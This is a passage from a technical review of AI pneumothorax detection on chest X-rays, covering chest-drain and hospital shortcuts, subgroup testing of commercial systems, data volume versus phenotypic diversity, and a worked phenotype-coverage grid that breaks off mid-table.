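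The third test used limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". The overall AUROC was 0.91. It was 0.98 for metal implants, which made up 11% of the abnormal images, and lowest, at 0.76, for degenerative joint disease, the most common subgroup at 43%. Metal is brighter than anything else on an X-ray, whereas joint degeneration is often faint, and the original labels had marked only 60% of the images showing it as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner's team thought this failure would rarely harm a patient, since degenerative disease is seldom urgent or unexpected.

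### Chest drains as a shortcut

The fourth cause, a misleading feature, could do much more harm. Doctors treat many pneumothoraces with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out. They then X-ray the patient again to check that the lung has expanded, and those images often carry the label "pneumothorax" too. The drain has sharp edges and is much easier to see than a pleural line. The training loss depends only on how well the network predicts the label, so the network can lower the loss by learning to recognise drains. A feature that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease is called a shortcut.

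Untreated patients are at a disadvantage. They are the ones an alert could help, but they have no drain and the training set contains fewer of them. Their pneumothoraces are also often smaller, and in the earlier check of ChestX-ray14, pneumothorax labels were less often correct when there was no drain. All four causes can therefore affect this subgroup.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the problem when a radiologist reviewed the errors of a published network trained on ChestX-ray14 and found that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then sorted the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. At a threshold that classified half of the healthy images as negative, the network missed about 1% of cases with a drain and 15% of those without.

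The team reported that 80% of the pneumothoraces in its test set had a drain, which does not quite fit the three AUROCs. If both groups were compared with the same negatives, that share would give an overall AUROC of 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. An overall AUROC of 0.87 would require a share of about 59%. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* draws on a later set of hand-made annotations. These mark drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in its ChestX-ray14 test set, or 63%, though the two test sets may contain different images. The exact share is uncertain, but the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not depend on it.

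### CheXNet tested by size and drain

Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, 2022) tested a public version of CheXNet, a network trained on ChestX-ray14, on images from a Munich hospital. One set had 6,258 X-rays of patients lying down, including 1,476 with a pneumothorax on one side. Medical students recorded the size of each pneumothorax and whether there was a drain, and a radiology resident reviewed the doubtful cases.

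Chest drains appeared in 73% of the pneumothorax images and 13% of the others. A program that detected drains perfectly and used nothing else in the image would therefore have an AUROC of (0.73 + 0.87) / 2, or 0.80, on these patients. CheXNet's AUROC ranged from 0.722 to 0.818 depending on the size of the pneumothorax, and was highest for those larger than 2 cm.

To separate the two effects, the team compared pneumothoraces without a drain against healthy lungs with a drain. A network that responds to drains scores the healthy lungs higher in these pairs. The AUROC was 0.593 for gaps under 1 cm, 0.483 for gaps of 1 to 2 cm and 0.550 for gaps over 2 cm, so the ranking was hardly better than chance even for large untreated pneumothoraces. For drained pneumothoraces against undrained healthy lungs, the AUROC was between 0.801 and 0.875.

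These comparisons are deliberately extreme, and few hospitals would see only such pairs. A second Munich set, closer to ordinary use, contained 563 upright emergency department X-rays without drains or other foreign material. On these, CheXNet's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.719, compared with 0.964 for radiology residents and 0.837 for residents in other specialties. CheXNet's developers had originally reported 0.889.

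Newer models show a similar pattern. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six vision-language models on ChestX-ray14 without further training. Five did better on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 in prevalence-adjusted average precision. The sixth was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in the paper's other test, on MIMIC-CXR, so it had little performance to lose.

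The study of MedCLIP, one of those six models, found a much smaller gap after its researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's features. The AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Its test set also divides the healthy images by drain, so within each group the drain cannot help to separate the sick from the healthy, and the comparison reveals less of the shortcut than the Munich one. The drain labels were also weak. People had marked the drains in pneumothorax images, but a network labelled the rest, using the same automatic method as in the six-model study. When the MedCLIP researchers looked at five images, three that the network had labelled as free of drains contained one.

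### Why a drain changes the ranking

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, attribute the shortcut to a difference in the starting probability of pneumothorax between images with and without a drain. They built training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax images had a drain and 75% of the other images did not. In these sets, a drain by itself triples the odds of a pneumothorax, and its absence divides them by 3. A well-trained network's scores reflect this difference.

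Suppose half of all the images show a pneumothorax, and the odds of one are 3 when the image shows a chest drain and 1/3 when it doesn't. One new image has no drain but shows a faint line that multiplies the odds by four. Its odds are 4 × 1/3, which gives a score of 57%. Another image has a drain, but the lung looks healthy, which halves the odds. Its odds are 0.5 × 3, which gives a score of 60%. The treated patient with the healthy lung therefore ranks above the untreated patient with the pneumothorax. If the developer removes the effect of the drain, the untreated patient scores 80% and the treated patient 33%, which corrects the order.

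Kina and Petersen did this by recalibrating the scores. They fitted one conversion from raw score to probability for images with drains and another for images without, so that both groups had the same assumed prevalence. Before recalibration, a network trained on CheXpert images had an AUROC of 0.995 on test images that followed the drain pattern and 0.23 on those that broke it. An AUROC of 0.23 means that the network gave the image without pneumothorax the higher score in more than three quarters of pairs. After recalibration, both figures were 0.73. The network had learned some real signs of pneumothorax, but the drain had outweighed them in the original scores.

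The same skewed data also biased classifiers built on two foundation models. Both had AUROCs of about 0.90 on images that fitted the pattern, but only 0.57 and 0.64 on those that did not. Using a larger pretrained model reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The test contained only 100 images, and the researchers had taken their CheXpert drain labels from an automatic detector, keeping only its most confident predictions. The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, and it can correct only a shortcut that someone has already identified.

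### A commercial system that held up

Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable result in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* They tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained to detect 124 findings, on 2,557 examinations from Australian clinics and MIMIC-CXR. Three chest radiologists labelled each examination, with access to the patient's earlier and later images and any CT reports.

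The team separated simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, in which the trapped air pushes the heart and central vessels towards the other side. It then removed one group of patients at a time and recalculated the AUROC:

| Patients included | Simple cases | AUROC, simple | Tension cases | AUROC, tension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 166 | 0.981 | 49 | 0.997 |
| No chest drain | 65 | 0.986 | 39 | 0.998 |
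| No air under the skin | 96 | 0.983 | 44 | 0.998 |
| No fractures or removed ribs | 130 | 0.979 | 45 | 0.997 |
| Not upright | 64 | 0.968 | 19 | 0.995 |

The researchers had decided in advance that a drop of more than 0.05 would matter clinically. The largest drop was 0.013, for simple pneumothorax in patients who were not upright, and its confidence interval ran from a drop of 0.030 to a gain of 0.001. In patients without drains, the software scored 0.986, slightly better than overall. A network that relied mainly on drains could not have scored that high, so this is good evidence that the software can recognise an untreated pneumothorax.

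The study left some kinds of failure untested. When it excluded drained patients, it excluded them from the healthy group too, so it did not compare untreated pneumothoraces with healthy lungs that had a drain, the comparison on which CheXNet failed. It reported AUROCs but not sensitivity at the threshold a hospital would use. In the example of the two patients above, a network could rank everyone correctly within each group and still give all the untreated patients low scores. Most importantly, the study had no subgroup for pneumothorax size.

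Annalise.ai, the developer, funded the work, and nine of the 11 authors were employed by or seconded to the company. One of the nine was also one of the three radiologists who set the reference labels. Oakden-Rayner, who had led the 2020 study, was also an author and declared no competing interests. The test images came from the same population as the training images, which tends to inflate measured performance, and the authors called for testing elsewhere.

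### Whether detailed labels explain the result

Seah and colleagues attribute the software's resilience to its long list of labels, which included drains, fractures and air under the skin. As circumstantial evidence, they point out that body position, the only subgroup they tested that was not on the list, had the largest drop. A pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down, so the drop would probably have occurred whatever the labels.

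The study cannot show that the extra labels made the difference, because no version of the software was trained without them. The developer had also trained it on more than 500,000 X-rays, each labelled by three radiologists, which avoids many of the errors in report-derived labels. That alone could explain much of the result. A drain label also does not stop a network from using drains as a sign of pneumothorax. It makes the network better at recognising drains, and the loss for pneumothorax still falls if the pneumothorax score depends on them. A drain label is certainly useful for testing, since it lets the developer measure performance separately on cases with and without drains.

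*Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, a 2021 study by a Munich team that included Siemens employees, gives more direct evidence on labelling. The researchers compared networks trained with different amounts of outlining, in which a person marks the edge of the collapsed lung. An outline shows the network where the pneumothorax is, so a network that responds to a drain elsewhere in the chest is no longer scored as fully correct.

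| Training data | AUROC, no drain | AUROC, drain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112,120 images, 47% of pneumothoraces outlined | 0.601 | 0.767 | 0.166 |
| 75,067 images, all pneumothoraces outlined | 0.831 | 0.892 | 0.061 |

The second network was trained on fewer images and fewer positive cases, but it did better on both groups and the gap between them shrank by nearly two thirds. For pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm, the drain no longer made a significant difference. But the second network's training data also came from additional hospitals, including a few per cent from the hospital that supplied the test images, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the improvement was due to the outlines.

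### Later tests of commercial systems

Gipson, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, tested the same version of Annalise CXR on 1,400 trauma patients in Melbourne, with CT as the reference. Seah was one of the authors, so the test was not fully independent. The software's AUROC for pneumothorax was still high, at 0.926, but at its standard threshold it detected only 67 of 171 cases (39.2%), compared with 33.1% in the radiologists' original reports. The software raised two false alarms in 1,229 patients without a pneumothorax, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more cases while keeping false alarms acceptably low.

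The fall from Seah's figures has several possible causes. All the Melbourne patients were lying down, and CT picks up cases that are not visible on the X-ray. The researchers did not record the size of the pneumothoraces, so their data cannot show whether the misses were mostly small ones. A later version of the product was one of four systems tested on 2,040 patients, and sensitivity in that test was significantly lower for small pneumothoraces, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging.

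Several of the developer's researchers extended the original approach to other findings. In *Analysis of line and tube detection performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) reported AUROCs above 0.99 for detecting three kinds of medical tube. The AUROCs for judging whether a tube was in the right place were lower, at 0.86 to 0.91, and the software performed worse on catheters inserted through the arm.

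In 2025, Ho and colleagues in Taiwan tested a different product, from the Korean company Lunit, on a set that included 30 small and 22 large pneumothoraces. They reported an overall AUROC of 0.965 but did not break it down by size. By the averaging rule, the AUROC for the small pneumothoraces must have been at least about 0.94, the value it would have if the software had ranked every large one perfectly. This is a strong result, although it rests on 30 patients and the researchers excluded cases with uncertain records.

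The 2026 Tokyo study is the most informative of the recent tests because it recorded so many features of each patient. Misses depended on the size and position of the pneumothorax but not noticeably on drains, so the shortcut found in CheXNet does not seem to affect this product much. Nakamura and colleagues also checked a less obvious subgroup, patients with chronic lung disease. After adjusting for size, the odds of detection were about three times as high in these patients as in those without it (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 8.74). Diseased lung is often denser than healthy lung, which might make its edge stand out, but the interval is wide and the finding needs confirmation. Injured patients made up 37% of the missed cases and 17% of the detected ones, but this difference was not statistically significant before or after adjusting for size.

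Another 2026 study, *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, covered several hospitals in two countries. With CT as the reference, the system did best on conspicuous findings, particularly pneumothorax and fractures, and worse on subtle or diffuse ones. The researchers counted only abnormalities that reviewers could also see on the X-ray, which excluded the hardest pneumothoraces. Results also varied between hospitals. Some of that variation could come from differences in patients rather than the software, since one hospital may treat mostly large pneumothoraces and another mostly small ones.

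## Data volume and phenotypic diversity

When software misses small pneumothoraces, or pneumothoraces in patients lying down, training it on more images helps if those images include the kinds of case it misses. Otherwise, the software may improve slightly, stay the same or get worse, and the outcome cannot be predicted from the size of the dataset.

### Five properties of a dataset

Data volume is the number of images or patients in a dataset, and prevalence is the share of them with a finding. Phenotypic diversity is how many phenotypes the dataset contains and how evenly the images are divided among them. Researchers can also express it as a score. Representativeness is how closely the proportions in the dataset match those among the patients a hospital will use the software on. Phenotype coverage is the share of the phenotypes expected in use for which the dataset has enough examples.

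A dataset can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose a general hospital sorts pneumothoraces into eight phenotypes by size (small or large), patient position (upright or lying down) and whether a chest drain is present. It wants at least 50 examples of each, although 50 is an arbitrary minimum and faint phenotypes would probably need more. The table shows four invented datasets, in which every image comes from a different patient.

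| Dataset | Images | Images with pneumothorax | Phenotypes present | Phenotypes with at least 50 examples | Similar to the hospital's patients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient archive | 1,000,000 | 2,000 (0.2%) | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | No, nobody is lying down or has a drain |
| Teaching set | 800 | 400 (50%) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | No, half the patients have a pneumothorax |
| Intensive care archive | 20,000 | 3,000 (15%) | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | No, nobody is upright |
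| The hospital's own recent X-rays | 10,000 | 300 (3%) | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | Yes |

The outpatient archive is by far the largest, but a network cannot learn from it what a pneumothorax looks like in a patient lying down, even if the same clinics added another ten million images.

The teaching set includes all eight phenotypes and is as diverse as a set of eight can be. But it is tiny, and its prevalence doesn't match that of any real hospital. The starting odds of a pneumothorax are 1 to 1 in the teaching set and about 1 to 32 at the hospital, so a network trained on the set would give scores that are much too high there unless the developer corrected them.

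X-rays from the hospital where a model will be used are the most representative of its patients, but they have the worst coverage of rare phenotypes because those phenotypes are as rare in the sample as they are in the hospital. A developer may therefore need one dataset with good coverage for training and a separate, representative one for estimating how many false alarms the hospital will get.

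Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues count 43,213 frontal images with edema (fluid in the lung tissue) in CheXpert and only one in VinDr-CXR. CheXpert has about nine times as many frontal images overall, so most of the gap must come from differences in patients and labelling.

### What 3.5 million images added

The best evidence on the effect of data volume comes from *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (Ilse, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft. The team started with two public foundation models, MedImageInsight, which was trained to match medical images to text, and RAD-DINO, which was trained on chest X-rays alone. They continued training each model on 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million and 3.5 million Mayo X-rays, with each set containing all the smaller ones.

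To test each model, the researchers froze it and trained a small classifier on its features for 19 findings and "no finding". They used the same set of about 1.5 million labelled images each time, so the number of labelled examples of each finding stayed the same and only the volume of pretraining data changed.

The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is nearly the same as average precision. For MedImageInsight, the average over the 20 labels followed the curve *a*·*x*^*k*, where *x* is the number of pretraining images, *a* is 0.447 and *k* is 0.012. Ten times as many images therefore raise the score by 2.8%, or about 1.4 points on a score of 50 out of 100. RAD-DINO had a *k* of 0.004, which gives a gain of only 0.9%.

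Because the curve is so flat, raising MedImageInsight's score by a tenth would take about 2,800 times as many images (1.1^(1/0.012)), or roughly 10 billion chest X-rays instead of 3.5 million. Ilse and colleagues also estimate that improving average performance may require billions of images. They conclude that simply collecting more images is not effective and that developers should concentrate on findings that are underrepresented or on which models perform poorly.

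The average hides larger gains for some findings. The table gives MedImageInsight's scores, out of 100, before and after pretraining on 3.5 million Mayo images and their reports:

| Finding | Prevalence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 10.39% | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| Pneumothorax | 2.61% | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Rib fracture | 2.28% | 45.1 | 51.8 |
| Enlarged pulmonary artery | 0.61% | 28.3 | 32.1 |
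| Adenopathy | 0.35% | 16.3 | 20.2 |
| Average of all 20 labels | | 50.3 | 52.8 |

Pneumothorax gained almost five points and pleural effusion only one, which is good evidence that volume can help with less common findings. The "before" column shows results for the public model, which had already been trained on about 500,000 chest X-rays and 3.3 million other medical images. The gains therefore measure the effect of adding Mayo images to that model, not the effect of going from 30,000 to 3.5 million images.

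Some of the benefit probably came from the source of the images rather than their number. The test X-rays were also from the Mayo Clinic, and on some tasks training on only 30,000 local images was enough to surpass the public model. On VinDr-CXR, a dataset from Vietnam, training on all 3.5 million images raised MedImageInsight's average from 52.0 to 58.9 but lowered RAD-DINO's from 60.2 to 57.7. That test used only about 900 images, so both estimates are imprecise. Training time also grew with the data, from 20 minutes for the smallest set to almost 41 hours for the largest, so the effect of more images can't be separated from the effect of longer training.

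The study gives little information about truly rare findings. The paper states that every finding had at least 10,000 training examples. Adenopathy's prevalence implies closer to 5,000, but that is still many times the 306 pneumothoraces in the PadChest training set discussed earlier. RAD-DINO's score for adenopathy, the rarest finding, did not improve (14.8 before and 14.1 after). The researchers did not divide the pneumothoraces by size or by the patient's position, so the gain from 76.8 to 81.6 could have come mostly from large ones.

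The models did not always perform best on the groups with the most images. Fujifilm scanners produced 38% of the images, yet both models scored about 6% lower on them than on images from the best-performing manufacturer. Ilse and colleagues suspect that wrongly tagged image files caused the gap. Scores were also 5% lower for outpatients, but this may be because outpatients have fewer abnormalities, and precision falls when abnormalities are less common.

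### Fewer images, chosen for variety

If much of a large collection is repetitive, a smaller and more varied selection should do nearly as well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this at Stanford in *A data- and compute-efficient chest X-ray foundation model beyond aggressive scaling*, using 1,235,004 pairs of X-rays and reports from 13 public datasets. They trained their model, CheXficient, on only 280,000 of the pairs.

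During training, the program selects from 640 X-ray and report pairs at a time. It computes their embeddings and compares them with six prototypes, points that represent typical cases. It discards the most distant 5% as probable errors, such as corrupted images or reports attached to the wrong X-ray. It then keeps the next most distant pairs, about a tenth, and reduces the rest to ten varied examples per prototype. The resulting set has fewer normal images and more of most abnormalities.

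On a test of 1,372 X-rays, CheXficient had an AUROC of 0.907 for pneumothorax, compared with 0.831 for the same network trained on 280,000 pairs chosen at random. It also did significantly better than a version trained on all 1,235,004 pairs. Over eight test sets, it did better than the full-data version on three, matched it on four and did worse on one, and it used about 60 hours of processor time instead of 220.

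Volume still mattered in this experiment, since scores rose on all eight tests for both the selected and the random sets as the researchers increased the number of pairs from 75,000. The selection also favoured longer reports and frontal views, so variety may not explain its whole advantage over random choice.

CheXficient did better than the versions without selection on 16 of the 26 findings in VinDr-CXR, but not consistently on findings that appear in fewer than 0.1% of training images, such as lung cysts and broken collarbones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the absolute number of examples was still too small. Selection can raise the share of a rare phenotype, but it can't add cases that the full collection lacks, and discarding the most distant 5% could remove some of the rarest cases.

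*Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) used 74 reference examples to select chest X-rays for training. A model trained on the selected tenth of the collection had an AUROC 11.8% higher than one trained on a random tenth, and it beat a model trained on the full collection on test images from the same source. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) studied a different task, reconstructing images from raw MRI signals. Larger networks stopped improving when trained on the largest public set of real brain scans, because the scans were too alike, but continued to improve when trained on a similar number of more varied simulated images.

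### Adding a second hospital

Few hospitals have 3.5 million X-rays, so developers usually get more volume by combining datasets. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with frontal images from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. For each of nine labels, including pneumothorax, the researchers trained one network on a single hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on new patients from both hospitals. With nine labels and 12 ways to choose a first and a second hospital, there were 108 comparisons.

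They measured worst-group accuracy. They divided the test patients into four groups, those with and without the finding at each of the two hospitals, and took the lowest accuracy among the groups. A network that misses most pneumothoraces at one hospital therefore scores low even if it does well on all other patients.

Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings (43%), even though half the test groups came from that hospital and the first network had never seen its images. When the researchers cut the combined set to the size of the original, to remove the advantage of having more images, accuracy fell in 51% of settings. The extra images therefore made the difference between harm and benefit in only about eight settings.

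Adding data from a second hospital almost always improved results for an enlarged heart but seldom did for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies less on misleading clues when the finding is easy to recognise. If so, it would rely on them more for small pneumothoraces than for large ones, although the study did not distinguish between the two.

### Hospital identity as a shortcut

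Scanners, image processing and local routines leave traces in an X-ray that a network can detect. Compton and colleagues trained networks to identify which of four hospital datasets an X-ray came from, using only a small square from the centre of the image. The networks were right 73% of the time with squares of 8 × 8 pixels and 99.4% of the time with squares of 128 × 128 pixels, compared with 25% for guessing.

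Networks trained only to detect disease also pick up traces of the hospital an image came from. A simple classifier using their embeddings could tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, even hospitals absent from the training data. Predictions of disease from the same embeddings were only 70% to 80% accurate.

Hospital identity becomes a shortcut when a finding's prevalence differs between hospitals. In this study, 9.25% of CheXpert images had a pneumothorax label, compared with 0.31% of PadChest images, so the starting odds were about 33 times as high for a CheXpert image. If one X-ray from each hospital showed the same faint line, and that line multiplied the odds by 30, a network that recognised the hospital would give the CheXpert patient a score of about 75% and the PadChest patient about 9%. With a threshold of 50%, it would flag only the CheXpert patient.

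The results fit this explanation. In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy rose in the two groups for which the hospital predicts the right answer and fell in the other two. Harm was also more likely when the added hospital had a lower prevalence than the first.

Part of this harm may come from using one threshold for every hospital. If the prevalences stay the same, 75% and 9% are both reasonable scores, and a separate threshold at each hospital would catch both patients. Recalibrating by hospital should be easier than the recalibration by chest drain that Kina and Petersen tried, because a developer always knows which hospital an image came from. Worst-group accuracy cannot distinguish this problem from a more serious one, in which the network learned the hospital's traces at the expense of the signs of disease and no threshold would correct it. Recalibration would also be unavailable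 for a new hospital, whose images carry different traces.

The usual pooled AUROC can hide the shortcut. A program that recognised only the hospital, and gave every CheXpert image a high score and every PadChest image a low one, would have an AUROC of 0.67 on the combined data, because about 98% of the pneumothoraces come from CheXpert and about 36% of the images without one come from PadChest. Within either hospital, its AUROC would be 0.5. According to Compton and colleagues, an earlier study by Zech and colleagues found that training on two hospitals improved accuracy and AUROC on a test set that mixed them. Such a gain is hard to interpret without separate results for each hospital.

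#### Balancing the hospitals

A developer can remove the link between hospital and disease by discarding images without the finding from the lower-prevalence hospital until the prevalences match. Compton and colleagues found that this balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 settings where adding a second hospital had hurt performance, but the combined set then beat the single hospital in only 33 of them. Balancing worsened the result in 26 of the 61 settings where the second hospital had helped.

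The probable reason is the loss of data. Raising PadChest's pneumothorax prevalence from 0.31% to CheXpert's 9.25% by discarding images would leave only about 3,000 of its roughly 99,700 images without a pneumothorax. When the researchers held training set size constant, balanced data from two hospitals did worse than one hospital's data in only 16% of settings. Weighting the images instead of discarding them might avoid the loss, but the researchers did not test that.

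### Which hospital to add

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tried to predict which added data would help. They used patient records, not X-rays, from 12 American hospitals to predict which intensive care patients would die. Each hospital supplied 1,500 patients for training and 400 for testing.

Their argument starts from the mismatch between the training data and the patients on whom the model will be used. Adding data from a new hospital shifts the training mix towards that hospital's patients. If those patients differ from the target patients much more than the existing mix does, the mismatch grows as the dataset grows. The model improves only if the benefit of more data outweighs the harm from this mismatch.

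The researchers measured the difference between two hospitals by training a simple classifier to tell their records apart, with higher classifier confidence indicating a larger difference. This score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUROC when a model trained at one hospital was used at another, so it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in that change. Differences in patients' age, sex and race had no significant correlation with the change in AUROC.

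The score was still useful for choosing hospitals to add. For one hospital, a simple statistical model (logistic regression) gave these results:

| Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The hospital's own patients | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus a mixture of the other hospitals | 0.842 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |

At another hospital, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals, which suggests more flexible models benefit more from data volume. The differences are small, and each test set had only 400 patients.

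This method would need changes before it could work on X-rays. A classifier can distinguish almost any two X-ray datasets by their scanner traces, so every pair would probably look very different. Choosing similar hospitals also works against coverage, because the hospital with the most unfamiliar patients may be the one with the missing phenotypes. Shen and colleagues saw a possible sign of this conflict in the example above, where adding the three most similar hospitals raised the AUROC but lowered accuracy in the worst-performing patient group from 0.750 to 0.500, though the groups were small.

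Sometimes a developer has no way to know which data source is better. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) compares glaucoma detection networks trained on one dataset or two and tested on a third. Training on both gave an average AUROC of 0.695, 0.048 below the better single source and 0.034 above the worse one. Combining the datasets protected against choosing the worse source, but on average it did no better than using a single source. Identifying the better source would have required labelled images from the third dataset.

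### When all the rare cases come from elsewhere

The shortcut is strongest when a developer adds only positive cases. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with 5,997 breast X-ray screening examinations from Newfoundland and Labrador, few of them suspicious. They then added biopsy-confirmed abnormal cases from two public collections, one of scanned film images and the other of digital images from China. All the normal examinations still came from the Canadian programme.

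The classifier's AUROC on Canadian patients was 0.737 before any cases were added. It fell to 0.640 with the film cases, 0.644 with the Chinese cases and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity dropped from 66% to 53–55%, while specificity hardly changed. When the researchers trained the same kind of classifier to identify the source of each image, its average AUROC was 0.9998, even though they had prepared all the images the same way.

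In the combined training set, every image from the public collections was abnormal, so a model could classify those images correctly just by recognising their source. This does not help with the Canadian patients, who all come from one source. The added cases were also mostly obvious, whereas those found in screening are often faint. Either difference could have caused the drop, and the experiment does not separate them.

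The team trained only the network's final layer, and a fully retrained network might have adapted better. The test set was also small, with at most a few dozen suspicious examinations. But the same thing could easily happen with pneumothorax. A developer who lacks pneumothorax cases in patients lying down might add 900 from another hospital's intensive care unit but no healthy images from there. The network could then lower its loss by recognising that unit's scanner.

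### When volume is enough

The Mayo Clinic and Compton results are compatible because the two studies used their extra images differently. Ilse and colleagues used theirs for pretraining, and all the images came from one institution, so differences between hospitals could not help predict a finding. Compton's team trained directly on disease labels from hospitals with different prevalences. The Mayo score was also an average over all patients, while Compton's depended on the worst of four groups.

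The number of images also affects common and rare cases differently. *Representation Matters* (2021) models a group's error with two counts, the number of training examples from that group (*n*_g) and the total number from all groups (*n*):

error = *A* / *n*_g^*p* + *B* / *n*^*q* + *C*

The first term shrinks only as the dataset gains examples of the group. The second shrinks with any additional data, because all images help the network learn general features such as edges, ribs and the outline of the lung. *C* is the error that remains however much data there is. The researchers fitted the model to 1,240 training runs and found that it followed the trends well, but some estimated constants were very uncertain.

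In an example with an invented phenotype, *A* is 1, *B* is 30, *C* is 0.10 and both exponents are one half. The dataset has 100,000 images, and 100 of them show the phenotype.

| Change to the dataset | Total images | Images with the phenotype | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100 | 29.5% |
| Add 900,000 images without the phenotype | 1,000,000 | 100 | 23.0% |
| Add 900 images with the phenotype | 100,900 | 1,000 | 22.6% |
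| Add 900,000 images from the original source | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 16.2% |

In this example, adding 900 images that show the phenotype reduces the error about as much as adding 900,000 that don't. The error falls most with ten times as much data from a source that contains the phenotype, since that reduces both error terms. Adding images without the phenotype soon has little effect. Another 9 million would lower the error only from 23.0% to about 21.0%, and it could never fall below 20% with only 100 examples of the phenotype.

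Adding images is therefore most likely to help when the dataset is still small, or when the phenotype is common enough in the source to reach a useful number of examples. A million images will include about 1,000 examples of a phenotype present in one image in 1,000, but only about ten of one present in one image in 100,000. A developer would do better to search directly for cases this rare. More images from a source that has no patients with the phenotype will not add any examples of it.

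The formula assumes that the new images differ from the old ones only in what they show. If they come from another hospital, the network may learn to recognize the hospital instead of the finding. This risk is greatest when the finding is much more common at one hospital than the other, when it is faint, or when one hospital supplies nearly all the examples of a phenotype. Images without the finding, from the same hospital and the same kind of patient, make this shortcut less useful. For pneumothorax in patients lying down, these are X-rays of patients without pneumothorax, also lying down, taken in the same unit on the same machines.

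## Checking coverage against a list of presentations

A developer can check a dataset by listing the phenotypes that will appear when the software is in use and counting the patients in the dataset who show each one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this schema completion, because it fills out the schema, the set of labels that came with the dataset. They propose it for test data, where the person who writes the schema decides in advance which subgroups matter and experts then label the images for them. The same list is useful for training data, where an empty entry means the network has had no labelled examples of that phenotype.

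### Writing the list

The list depends on the software's intended use. For software that alerts staff in emergency departments and intensive care units to untreated pneumothorax in adults, the list must include patients lying down, patients on ventilators and images from portable machines, but it can leave out children. Software for an outpatient clinic would need a different list, so the same dataset could cover one use well and the other badly.

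The developer next lists the findings and can often borrow from existing lists. Bustos and colleagues arranged PadChest's labels in three trees, for findings, diagnoses and body locations, and a radiologist with 20 years' experience reviewed them. The schema in *RadPRISM* (2026) is more compact. It has six yes-or-no entries for devices, with chest drains separate from breathing tubes and central venous catheters, and it grades findings such as atelectasis from 0 to 3.

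The list then divides each finding by the features that change its appearance or urgency. For pneumothorax, these are its size, the location of the air, the patient's position, any devices, and accompanying findings such as pleural effusion or air under the skin. Size categories need measured limits because "large" means different things under the British and American guidelines.

The list should also include mimics, which look like the finding but are something else. Skin folds and emphysema with large air spaces caused most of the false alarms in the Tokyo study. A network trained on few images of skin folds may mark them as pneumothorax, and testing it on images without skin folds will not reveal the problem. The edge of the shoulder blade and a chest drain beside a fully re-expanded lung also belong on the list. Some datasets already label mimics for other findings. *PadChest-GR* has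 89 images labelled "nodule", 68 labelled "nipple shadow" and 103 labelled "pseudonodule", so a developer can check how often software confuses them.

The developer then counts patients rather than images, because a hundred images of one intensive care patient could make a phenotype look well covered when only one patient in the training data has it. In ChestX-ray14, according to Oakden-Rayner, the 7% of patients with more than ten X-rays account for 45% of the images, and 18 patients have more than 100 each.

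Finally, the developer marks every entry that has no cases or fewer than a chosen minimum, and repeats the count for the test set. Entries that the dataset does not record need a separate mark because their counts are unknown, not zero.

### A worked pneumothorax grid

All the counts in this example are invented. The developer splits pneumothorax by four features with two values each: size (widest gap up to 2 cm, or more than 2 cm), location of the air (top of the chest, or elsewhere), patient position (upright or lying down) and chest drain (absent or present). This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells. A patient X-rayed before and after treatment counts once in each of two cells. The developer wants at least 50 patients per cell for training and 30 for testing.

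| Size, place of air, position | Training, no drain | Training, drain | Test, no drain | Test, drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, top, upright | 210 | 64 | 41 | 14 (thin) |
| Small, top, lying | 38 (thin) | 57 | 6 (thin) | 12 (thin) |
| Small, elsewhere, upright | 12 (thin) | 21 (thin) | 2 (thin) | 5 (thin) |
| Small, elsewhere, lying | 9 (thin) | 33 (thin) | 0 (empty) | 7 (thin) |
| Large, top, upright | 146 | 118 | 31 | 22 (thin) |
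| Large, top, lying | 27 (thin) | 96 | 4 (thin) | 19 (thin) |
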